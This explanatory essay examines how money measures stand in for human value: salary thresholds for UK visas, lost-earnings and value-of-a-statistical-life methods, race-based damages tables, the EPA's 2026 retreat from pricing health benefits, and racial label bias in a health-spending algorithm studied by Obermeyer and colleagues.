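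The exceptions show where the Home Office does not trust salary as a proxy for value. A newly qualified nurse in England started on about £31,000 in 2025, far below the general minimum, and could qualify only because the minimum is lower for health and education jobs with national pay scales. Recent graduates and some people with doctorates also get reductions. A skilled worker in a low-paid occupation without an exception, such as a museum conservator, cannot qualify this way.

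The general minimum is the same in London as in the north-east of England, where pay is lower. Median full-time pay in Britain was about £39,000 in 2025, so more than half of full-time jobs pay less than the general minimum, and the share is larger for women than for men. These figures for all jobs do not show how many migrants the minimum has kept out. Visa numbers can't easily show that either, because in July 2025 the Home Office also ended overseas recruitment of care workers and restricted most sponsorship to graduate-level jobs.

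Pay may also come to decide how soon migrants can settle permanently. Skilled workers have usually been able to apply after five years. In November 2025 the Home Office proposed a standard wait of ten years, falling to five for people who had earned at least £50,270 for three years and to three for those who had earned at least £125,140. Someone on £50,000 could then wait five years longer than a colleague on £50,300. The Home Office also proposed a shorter wait for some public service workers, whose salaries it did not expect to reflect their contribution.

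## Putting a price on a human life

The British visa rules use salary to estimate what a worker will contribute. Courts and governments have also used it to put a monetary value on a death. A court needs a figure to decide how much to award the family, and a regulator needs one to compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it would prevent.

### Valuing people at their lost earnings

The older way to reach such a sum is the human-capital method, which values a person at the income they would have earned had they lived:

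value = sum over future years *t* of (chance of being alive × expected earnings) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

The discount rate *r* makes later income count for less, because money received now can earn interest. With *r* at 3 percent, a dollar a year for 25 years is worth $17.41 today, ignoring the chance of an early death from some other cause.

| Person | Annual earnings | Years counted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
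| Banker | $300,000 | 25 | $5.2 million |
| Paid carer | $30,000 | 25 | $522,000 |
| Daughter who does the same work for her father | $0 | 25 | $0 |
| Retired teacher | $0 | 0 | $0 |

Under this method, the banker's life is worth ten times the carer's, and the daughter's is worth nothing. Analysts often correct the daughter's figure by adding the cost of hiring someone to replace her, which raises it to $522,000. This correction adds little to the retired teacher's figure. In a stricter version of the method, analysts also subtract what a person consumes, so a pensioner who lives on $25,000 a year for another 15 years has a value of about −$298,000. In 2001 the consultancy Arthur D. Little applied similar logic in a report for the cigarette maker Philip Morris. Philip Morris apologised for the report, which counted the Czech state's savings on pensions and health care when smokers died early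 as a benefit of smoking.

The method does measure a real loss, since a family that relied on the banker's income has lost more income than one that relied on the carer's. An insurance adviser could sensibly use the formula to tell either family how much cover to buy. But it is a poor guide to whose safety is worth paying for, because people want to stay alive for reasons other than their future wages.

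A memo that Ford's analysts wrote for federal regulators in 1973 shows how much can depend on the choice of method. They estimated that preventing fuel leaks in rollover crashes would cost $11 a vehicle on 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. The analysts used the government's own figure of about $200,000 a death, most of it lost earnings, and put the total benefit at $49.5 million. At any value above about $690,000 a death, the same sums would have favoured the safer design. (The memo later became notorious in connection with the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind, but it covered rollovers in all US cars and light trucks.)

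### Valuing small cuts in risk

US regulators now mostly use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money a group would pay in total for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and that each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die:

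VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) write in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life." Nobody in the group has agreed to die for $10 million, and few of them could raise that much to escape certain death. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction in a 1968 essay, where he noticed that people will send money to save a particular sick child but resist a small tax that would prevent several deaths among strangers. The VSL applies only to the second kind of decision, in which nobody knows who will die, and not to the rescue of a known person, such as a trapped miner.

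Many estimates come from wages in risky jobs. Economists collect data on thousands of workers and estimate an equation of this kind:

ln(wage) = *a* + *b* × risk of death at work + *c* × other features of the worker and the job

If workers on $60,000 a year earn 1.5 percent more for each extra annual death per 10,000 workers, they get $900 for accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $9 million. The estimate is reliable only if the comparison accounts for other features that affect pay. Dangerous jobs often go to people who earn little because they have few alternatives, so a careless comparison can suggest that workers accept lower wages in order to take risks. Workers may also misjudge the danger, and those who mind it least are the most likely to take the job. Where employers have power over wages, the extra pay may be too low.

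Other economists use surveys to ask people what they would pay for a safer car or cleaner air. People often give much the same answer for a 1 in 100,000 reduction in their risk of dying as for a 2 in 100,000 reduction, although the second should be worth about twice as much. If someone would pay $100 for either, their answer implies a VSL of $10 million when the survey asks about the smaller reduction and $5 million when it asks about the larger one.

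So official figures for the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, while British transport officials use roughly £2 million, a figure based on a 1990s survey. The difference in incomes between the two countries is far too small to explain the gap. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that reviewers have checked VSL research unusually thoroughly, and cite an OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries. This scrutiny is a good reason to think the VSL is in the millions, but a weaker reason to trust any particular figure.

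US agencies generally apply the same value of a statistical life (VSL) to rich and poor Americans, even though willingness to pay rises with income. They have been less consistent about age. In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published alternative estimates that valued the life of someone over 70 at 37 percent less than that of a younger adult. Critics called this the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped it the next year.

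### Damages in court

When someone's negligence kills or disables a worker, American courts still usually include the income the worker would have earned in the damages. A child victim has no earnings record to project, so economists hired as expert witnesses use averages, and many have used separate averages for men and women and for different races. In a 2009 survey by the National Association of Forensic Economics, about 92 percent of respondents said they took sex into account, and about 44 percent said they took race into account.

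Economists who use these tables argue that damages should restore what the victim would have had, and that averages for narrower groups predict this better. But the averages reflect past discrimination, and using them assumes it will continue throughout the child's working life. Women's averages are also lower because many women cut their hours to raise children, which the human-capital method counts as a loss of value.

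The tables can also affect who gets hurt. Suppose lead paint in a flat has a 2 percent chance of permanently harming a child, and removing it costs $18,000. If a court would award $1 million in lost earnings for a white child, the landlord's expected liability is $20,000, and removing the paint saves money. If it would award $760,000 for a Black child, the expected liability is $15,200, and a landlord who cares only about money leaves the paint on the wall. The law professors Ronen Avraham and Kimberly Yuracko have made this argument against race-based tables. It assumes that landlords calculate their liability carefully. Most landlords probably don't, but a company choosing a site for a chemical plant might.

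In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson*, a lead-paint case heard by a federal court in Brooklyn in 2015, the landlord's side argued that the child, who was Hispanic, would probably not have earned an advanced degree. Judge Jack Weinstein refused to let ethnicity count and noted that both of the child's parents had degrees. A California law that took effect in 2020 goes further and forbids courts to reduce damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender. Members of Congress have proposed a similar rule for federal courts, the Fair Calculations in Civil Damages Act, but Congress had not passed it by the time California acted. Such laws still allow damages to depend on earnings, the main source of inequality, so a Californian lawyer's family can receive several times as much as a cleaner's.

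### The September 11 fund

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a fund to compensate the injured and the families of the dead, and required its administrator, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, to take account of each victim's lost earnings. Feinberg added a standard amount for suffering, $250,000 for each person killed plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant, and subtracted life insurance and similar payments. If two men on very different salaries each left a wife and two children, both families got $550,000 for suffering but very different sums for lost earnings. To narrow such gaps, Feinberg used men's longer average working lives for women too, and ended his standard tables at an income of about $231,000.

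The awards for about 2,880 deaths ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million and averaged just over $2 million. Relatives asked Feinberg why a firefighter's life was worth less than a banker's. In his book *What Is Life Worth?* (2005), he concluded that Congress had made a mistake and that any future fund should pay the same for every death. He followed that principle when he ran the fund for victims of the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech.

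Congress had a practical reason for tying the awards to earnings. Families who took the money gave up their right to sue the airlines, and a flat payment might have led high earners' families to sue instead, since they could have expected large awards in court. About 97 percent of the families of the dead joined the fund, so the rule seems to have kept people out of court. But many families understood the awards as a public statement of what the country had lost, and earnings were a poor measure of that.

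### The 1995 climate dispute

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, faced a similar problem across countries. For its 1995 report, the British economist David Pearce and several colleagues reviewed estimates of the cost of global warming. The studies they drew on adjusted the VSL for income, putting it at about $1.5 million in rich countries and roughly a tenth of that in the poorest. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments to reject the idea that lives had different values in different countries, and the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, organised protests among economists and officials.

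Suppose warming kills 10,000 people in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones. Valuing each life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones puts the cost of the deaths at $15 billion and $13.5 billion, or $28.5 billion in all. Valuing every life at $1.5 million raises the total to $150 billion, which would justify a much larger cut in emissions.

Pearce's side had a reason for using a lower VSL in poor countries. A poor country has to weigh spending on safety against spending on food and schools, and using a rich country's VSL would lead it to spend too much of its own limited budget on preventing small risks. But this reasoning does not fit climate change, because people in rich countries had produced most of the emissions and people in poor countries would bear much of the harm. The amount Bangladeshis can afford to pay to avoid a flood is a poor measure of what others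 owe for causing it. In the summary they approved, the governments distanced themselves from the figures, and Pearce and his colleagues refused to rewrite the chapter.

### Distributional weights

Economists can correct for income without abandoning willingness to pay. They multiply each person's benefits and costs by a distributional weight:

weight = (median income / person's income)^η

Here η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. (It is unrelated to the η economists use for the supply of workers to a firm.) If η is 0, an extra dollar counts the same for everyone. If η is 1, it counts twice as much for someone with half the income.

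Suppose a regulator can clean the air in one of two towns, each with 100,000 residents. The clean-up would remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for each resident. People in the rich town earn $120,000 and would each pay $200 to remove that risk, while people in the poor town earn $30,000 and would each pay $50. The national median income is $60,000.

| η | Benefit in the rich town | Benefit in the poor town |
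|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | $20 million | $5 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1.3 | $8.1 million | $12.3 million |
| 1.4 | $7.6 million | $13.2 million |

With η at 1, the weights exactly cancel the difference in willingness to pay, so one prevented death counts the same in both towns. With η above 1, a prevented death counts for more in the poor town, because the clean-up is then worth more to people for whom $50 is a bigger sacrifice.

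Weights apply to costs as well. If the clean-up adds $80 to each electricity bill in the poor town, its residents are worse off at any weight, because they were willing to pay only $50 for it. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who reviewed regulations for President Obama, has objected to applying one national VSL everywhere because a high VSL can force poor people to buy more safety than they want when they pay for their own protection. This objection doesn't apply when a company's shareholders or the taxpayer pays.

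The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, set out weights with an η of 1.3 for use alongside unweighted results. In November 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for analysing regulations, to allow US agencies to use weights with an η of 1.4. President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn on 31 January 2025 and restored the 2003 version, under which agencies describe who gains and who loses but do not weight the totals.

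### Can some goods have a price at all?

Some philosophers object to putting any price on a life, whatever the weights. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, such as using a tool, respecting a colleague or loving a child, and that a price suits only the tool. She also questions whether the extra pay in risky jobs shows how workers value their lives. An economist who reads it that way misdescribes the choice of a miner who takes a dangerous job to feed a family, because the miner is meeting an obligation.

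Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) distinguishes two objections to markets. One is that they are unfair when some people have little money, and the other is that putting a price on something can change it. He illustrates the second with nurseries in Israel that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late pickups increased, apparently because parents stopped feeling guilty and treated the fine as a fee. Weights could address the unfairness, but they would not stop a price from changing the thing it is attached to.

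In *Contested Commodities* (1996), the legal scholar Margaret Radin argues that describing bodily integrity as an asset its owner might trade can harm people even before anyone buys or sells, because it gives them a worse understanding of themselves. She does not want courts to stop awarding damages. She has suggested that a payment can show that a wrong was done and that the victim's rights matter, without being treated as equal to what the victim lost. On that view, Feinberg's equal payments make much more sense than his original formula.

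Most economists answer that a regulator cannot avoid putting a value on preventing a death. If a road agency builds a $3 million barrier that is expected to prevent one death, but rejects a $6 million barrier that would also prevent one, it has acted as if preventing a death were worth between $3 million and $6 million. An agency that never states its figure may spend $50 million to prevent a death on one road and refuse to spend $1 million to prevent one on another. In the 1990s, Tammy Tengs and John Graham studied 185 life-saving measures in the United States and calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would save about 60,000 more lives a year. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, pointed out that many of the wasteful measures in their data had never been put into practice, so the true gain is smaller by an unknown amount.

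The economist Kip Viscusi adds that refusing to put a price on life can leave it with a low one. In the early 1980s, the US workplace safety agency wanted employers to label hazardous chemicals. Its officials thought life too sacred to value, so they counted only lost earnings and medical bills, which they called the cost of death. The White House budget office rejected the rule because its costs exceeded its benefits. The government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute, and he used the value of a statistical life (VSL) instead. That raised the estimated benefits roughly tenfold, and the Reagan administration approved the rule. This is one case and the account is Viscusi's own, but it clearly shows how refusing to value life can lead officials to undercount the benefits of protecting it.

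Anderson's answer to the road example seems right about what the spending means. Parents stop spending on their child's safety at some point, and nobody concludes that the child has a price. A budget forces a decision, and the decision need not express a valuation. But this answer does not help the road agency decide which barrier to build, and Viscusi's case suggests that someone else may then decide by counting only what already has a price.

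### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In January 2026 the EPA issued a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines and announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health gains from reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). These particles are small enough to reach deep into the lungs, and reducing them had accounted for most of the benefits in many of the agency's analyses.

EPA (2026) said that the agency's earlier figures had given the public a "false sense of precision", but it did not object to pricing life in principle. The effects of pollution become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner, and the agency doubted whether it should count gains in places that already meet the national standard in the same way as gains elsewhere. It most criticized the shortcut of multiplying the tons of pollution avoided by an average benefit per ton. This assigns the same benefit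 to avoiding a ton released upwind of Chicago as to avoiding one in an empty part of Wyoming, though the first harms more people. The agency said it would keep counting tons until it had enough confidence in its models to price the effects, and would seek peer review for new methods.

Hubbell and Krupnick, who work at the research institute Resources for the Future, dispute nearly all of this. The EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and expert panels had repeatedly approved its methods. The national standard is a policy decision, and most of the evidence suggests that particles still cause deaths at levels below it. Hubbell led the team that built the EPA's software for these estimates, so he is defending his own work. Their best point, which does not depend on his authority, is that costs are uncertain too, yet the agency kept estimating them in dollars. Its turbine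 analysis puts the rule's net savings at $34 million to $87 million at a 3 percent discount rate. The range is that wide because it rests on a guess that companies will build two to four efficient turbines every five years.

The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It agrees with the agency that past estimates tended to exaggerate the benefits, but rejects leaving them out altogether. The agency denies having done that. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering," a spokesperson told ABC News (2026).

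The turbine rule is too small to settle the matter. *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026) reports that a 2024 draft came with health benefits of up to $670 million. Those benefits would have shrunk whether or not anyone priced them, because the final rule was much weaker. The draft would have cut nitrogen oxides by almost 2,700 tons in 2032, while the final version would cut them by between 15 and about 300 tons.

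In February the EPA repealed its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic metals from coal and oil power plants. According to the National Law Review, the agency put a dollar value on the health effects when it proposed the repeal in June 2025, but dropped them from the final version. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026) compared the agency's 2024 and 2026 figures.

| | 2024 limits | 2026 repeal |
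|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs | $790 million | $670 million saved |
| Health effects of PM2.5 and ozone | $260 million gained | No figure |
| Climate effects | $130 million gained | No figure |
| Effects of mercury and other toxic metals | No figure | No figure |

Critics complained that the agency had counted the costs of the limits but not the benefits. Even with the priced benefits included, the costs would have been larger. The EPA put those benefits at $390 million in 2024, about half the cost, and adopted the limits anyway. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* gives slightly higher figures for 2024, but the costs still exceed the benefits. The main purpose of the limits was to reduce mercury and other toxic metals, but the EPA has priced only one part of the harm these cause. In its 2011 analysis of the original mercury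 limits, it valued the IQ losses they would prevent at about $4 million to $6 million a year and put no figure on the other effects. In this case, including every available price would have helped the people who wanted to repeal the 2024 limits.

The omission matters far more for September's repeal of most carbon limits on power plants. EPA (2026) announced savings of up to $310 billion. At a VSL of $10 million, and ignoring discounting and every other kind of harm, 31,000 extra deaths would offset the full $310 billion, but the agency gave no estimate of deaths. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than double the agency's savings. Greene's *EPA Carbon Repeal* (2026) reports another estimate from the institute, which puts the damage from fine particles at $157 billion to $476 billion up to 2050. The width of that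 range gives some support to the EPA's complaint about precision, but even the low end is a large cost, and readers of the agency's announcement would see only the savings.

The economists' reply therefore holds up fairly well for public debate. When an agency states costs in dollars but describes health effects only in words or tons of pollution, the health effects are easier to overlook. It is hard to say how much the missing dollar figures changed the decisions, because the administration had promised to cut regulation and might have made the same repeals even if the figures had been included.

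The reply fits the law less well. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that Congress wrote most of the Clean Air Act so that the EPA would not have to weigh costs against priced health benefits. Presidents introduced the cost-benefit analyses through orders that courts do not enforce. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national limits on common pollutants. Those limits must protect health with an adequate margin of safety. This is close to what Anderson would want, and it avoids the trap in Viscusi's story because neither side of the decision has a price.

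Opponents have challenged all three of the 2026 rules in court. Six health and environmental groups sued over the turbine rule in March, and NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life* lists the refusal to price health among their complaints. The oil and gas industry has also challenged that rule. The stricter national limit on fine particles that the EPA adopted in 2024 has survived so far. The EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike it down, arguing among other things that the agency's previous leaders had ignored the cost to business. *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule* (Daly, 2026) reports that the court refused in June 2026. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026) announced that business groups and 25 states had asked the Supreme Court to take up the case.

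## Medical spending as a measure of medical need

Regulators price health in published documents, which critics can read and challenge in court. A money measure is harder to spot when it is the label that an algorithm learns to predict. The best-known case is a commercial product that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the product gave the same score.

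Many hospitals run care-management programmes for people with complex illnesses. Nurses follow these patients closely, and hospitals reserve extra appointments for them to try to prevent emergencies. The programmes are expensive, so a hospital can enrol only a few people, ideally those who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to estimate, hospitals assume that the sickest patients will benefit most and use software to predict who they will be. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

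The algorithm in the study used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. Hospitals treated the prediction as a score for medical need. The goal was to find sick people, but the label, meaning the quantity the algorithm was trained to predict, was spending. Label bias is the error that arises when a label differs systematically from the goal, often in ways that vary between groups.

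### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses, equally severe. The first lives near a hospital, has paid sick leave and sees specialists regularly, at a cost of $9,000 a year. The second can't easily take time off work and misses appointments, so their care costs $7,200. The algorithm's inputs include last year's bills, so it predicts $9,000 and $7,200, and both predictions are correct. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first patient gets a nurse. If each further illness adds $1,800 to spending, the second patient would need a fifth illness to match the first patient's score.

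Obermeyer and colleagues looked for this pattern in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the algorithm's scores and data on the patients' later costs and health, which outsiders studying commercial software rarely get.

They found that the scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked only costs would have concluded that the algorithm treated the two groups alike.

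But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in diabetes severity alone corresponds to about a 30 percent difference in death rates.

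The reason was that hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost $1,801 less a year on average, or $1,144 less if the specific conditions were also the same. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Total spending did not show this difference because Black patients were sicker, and so cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540).

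Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why spending differed. They suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments, even for people with insurance, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors also contribute. They cite an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The second figure does not show what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year that the scores were meant to predict, which no algorithm could know in advance. The simulation also replaced white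 patients only with Black ones, never with sicker white ones.

### Training on a different label

The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three new algorithms that differed only in their label. They trained each on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
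|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but its share of avoidable costs fell only from 18.7 to 18.2 percent. The programme was partly meant to save money, and avoidable costs matter more for savings because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies. A hospital concerned only with its budget would therefore have had little reason to prefer total cost, and some reason to prefer avoidable cost.

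Review by doctors did very little to undo the effect of the label. The hospital asked them to consider every patient above the 55th percentile for enrollment, and they could use what they knew about each one. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Picking at random from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 percent.

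After the study, the algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million people with commercial insurance. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers had the algorithm predict an index of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess fell to 7,758, which Obermeyer and colleagues report as an 84 percent reduction in bias. This figure measures how much less the scores understated Black patients' illness, not how many more Black patients would get help or whether anyone's health improved.

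The maker's analysis makes it unlikely that the main finding was limited to one hospital. But the more detailed results, such as the rise to 46.5 percent, come from one algorithm at one academic hospital, and could be quite different with other patients or another programme.

Removing cost from a measure does not by itself make it a good measure of need, and the replacement label has faults too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect doctors' judgement and local resources as well as disease. If patients who get less care also have more undiagnosed illness, counting diagnoses corrects only part of the bias. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* found that existing methods for identifying medically frail adults in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, miss most of those with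 functional disabilities and disproportionately miss Black, Native American and rural patients.

### Why more data can make the ranking worse

A designer who has only cost data might try to compensate by giving the algorithm more information about each patient. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can make the algorithm's estimates of medical need worse. The two patients, who have four illnesses each, illustrate the problem.

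| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses | 4 | 4 |
| Actual spending next year | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| Prediction from diagnoses alone | $8,100 | $8,100 |
| Prediction from diagnoses and past spending | $9,000 | $7,200 |

Using diagnoses alone, the algorithm mispredicts each patient's cost by $900 but correctly ranks the two as equal. Adding past spending removes the error but ranks the first patient higher. Since their diagnoses are identical, the added spending data reflects only their access to care.

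Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Leaving out a predictor gives better predictions of the goal if, among people who are alike on every other predictor, it goes up with the label but down with the goal, does the reverse, or has no relationship with the goal. The proof assumes that predictions change linearly with the added predictor. If the label differs from the goal only by independent random noise, the usual advice is right and more information generally helps.

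Their main example comes from criminal justice, where algorithms predict arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences and may be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the algorithm would therefore improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of crime. If living in that neighbourhood itself made people much more likely to offend, the algorithm should include it. Designers have to make an assumption about this because nobody has a full record of who commits crimes.

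In medicine, researchers can check the result against later illness. Obermeyer and colleagues had released a synthetic version of the hospital data to protect patients' privacy, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to train two models to predict cost. One model used all 150 available predictors, while the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic variables such as age, sex and race. They then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic conditions the next year.

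The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size tested, and also selected more Black patients. The larger model included all 22 extra predictors, so the comparison can't show which of them made its results worse. It does show that a hospital with only a cost label may rank patients' need more fairly and accurately by withholding information from the model. Training on a better label is still the more direct solution when health records are available.

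### What changed after 2019

New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the algorithm as Impact Pro, on 25 October 2019. They told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was accurate, but it did not answer the objection that hospitals were using predictions of cost to choose patients by need. The company also said that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care that doctors could address.

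Obermeyer told a Senate hearing in February 2024 that the company had worked with the researchers to rebuild the algorithm, but that it was unclear whether it was now selling the new version or the old one. He had seen no evidence that cost-predicting algorithms had been withdrawn, according to the hearing record, the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). The committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, gave a rough estimate that they still affected 100 million patients, but Obermeyer confirmed only that he believed the algorithms were still in use.

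In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) added that many developers market cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". He also noted that the same bias affects poor, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. Obermeyer co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms, so he has some stake in the matter, but a rule requiring developers to say what their products predict would be useful regardless of who proposed it.

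Regulators have asked for checks on algorithms but have not banned the use of spending as a measure of medical need. In early 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, told private insurers offering Medicare plans to make sure, before using an algorithm, that it would not create or worsen bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. An insurer that checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs could still have approved Impact Pro.

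Spending remains a common label. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that Medicaid programmes typically use scores that predict either future cost or future hospital and emergency visits to choose patients. Researchers in Norway recently built models to find future high-cost patients, for use in managing the health of the general population. They list the previous year's costs among the most important predictors in *Predicting high-cost healthcare users*. *Cluster analysis of high-cost patients in Japan* groups "high-need, high-cost" patients together as a target for intervention. These studies show that the approach is still current, but not how many hospitals use it to decide who gets extra care.

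### When it makes sense to predict cost

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers record it for every patient, and it measures all illnesses in the same unit. Obermeyer acknowledged in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost summarizes a patient's needs efficiently and that the figures can be used without cleaning. A simple count of illnesses gives mild asthma and advanced heart failure equal weight, but their costs usually differ greatly.

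Sometimes cost is both the label and the goal. A hospital planning next year's budget needs to know what its patients will cost, including those who will get less care than they need. *Nursing Process Data for Health Care Cost Prediction Using Machine Learning* describes systems that health services use for this purpose, including one in Spain that explains about 31 percent of the variation in patients' costs. For a budget, the two invented patients should get different predictions.

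The defence is weaker for care management, even when the programme's purpose is to save money. *Charlson comorbidity health analytics* reports that programmes that chose patients by high past costs have mostly been unsuccessful. One reason is that high costs usually fall the next year anyway. Someone who had an expensive operation last year may need little care this year, so a programme that selects on past spending will include some people whose high costs were temporary.

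Even a perfect measure of illness would not identify who benefits most. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose care will be expensive but who can gain little from a nurse's phone calls. Someone who has just started insulin may gain much more. In their study of 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State, some clinics switched from ranking patients by predicted emergency and hospital visits to ranking them by how many visits the programme was likely to prevent. Those clinics had about 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patients per month than expected from the trend at the other clinics. The result is promising, but the study was not randomised, and some of the researchers work for the company that runs the programme, which earns money when visits fall. Fewer visits are also a good sign only if patients are healthier rather than struggling to get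 care.

Medicare's payments to private insurers are a harder case, because the formula behind them is meant to predict cost. The government pays an insurer a sum for each member based on predicted spending, so that insurers don't lose money by covering sick people. But Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, point out that the spending data used to build the formula reflect existing inequalities in access to care.

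Researchers approximated the payment formula using records for 4.4 million people. Spending averaged $7,734 a year for Black patients and $8,557 for white patients, although both groups averaged 1.4 of the diagnosed conditions that count towards payment. The formula's predictions were $691 above actual spending for Black patients and $129 below it for white patients. Because the formula uses diagnoses, age, sex and similar factors, but not race or past spending, it sets much the same payment for people with the same diagnoses, even if one group has been getting less care.

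The extra $691 is an error if the formula is judged by how well it predicts cost. Removing it would pay insurers less for people who had been undertreated, leaving less money to treat them properly. The existing formula gives insurers money for extra care, though they may keep the difference as profit, and Reitsma and colleagues note that gaps in access remain. The formula also does not favour every disadvantaged group, since it predicted $448 less than Native American patients actually cost.

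Reitsma and colleagues also tested formulas that would pay more for several minority groups. One target added $518 a year for each Black patient, which they estimated was how much more would be spent if Black patients had the same access to care as white patients. The share of variation in spending that the formula explained stayed between 12.6 and 12.7 percent, so paying more would reduce accuracy very little. How much to add is a policy choice that can't be made with a cost model alone.

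### Harm without gaming

Unlike most failures of money measures, the care-management case did not require anyone to manipulate the measure. Colleges can raise their graduates' average pay by turning away applicants who look unlikely to earn much, but there is no sign that patients ran up bills to get a nurse or that hospitals inflated costs to raise scores. The developers had even left race out of the algorithm. Spending already understated Black patients' needs before anyone used it to select patients, so a search for cheating would not have revealed the problem.

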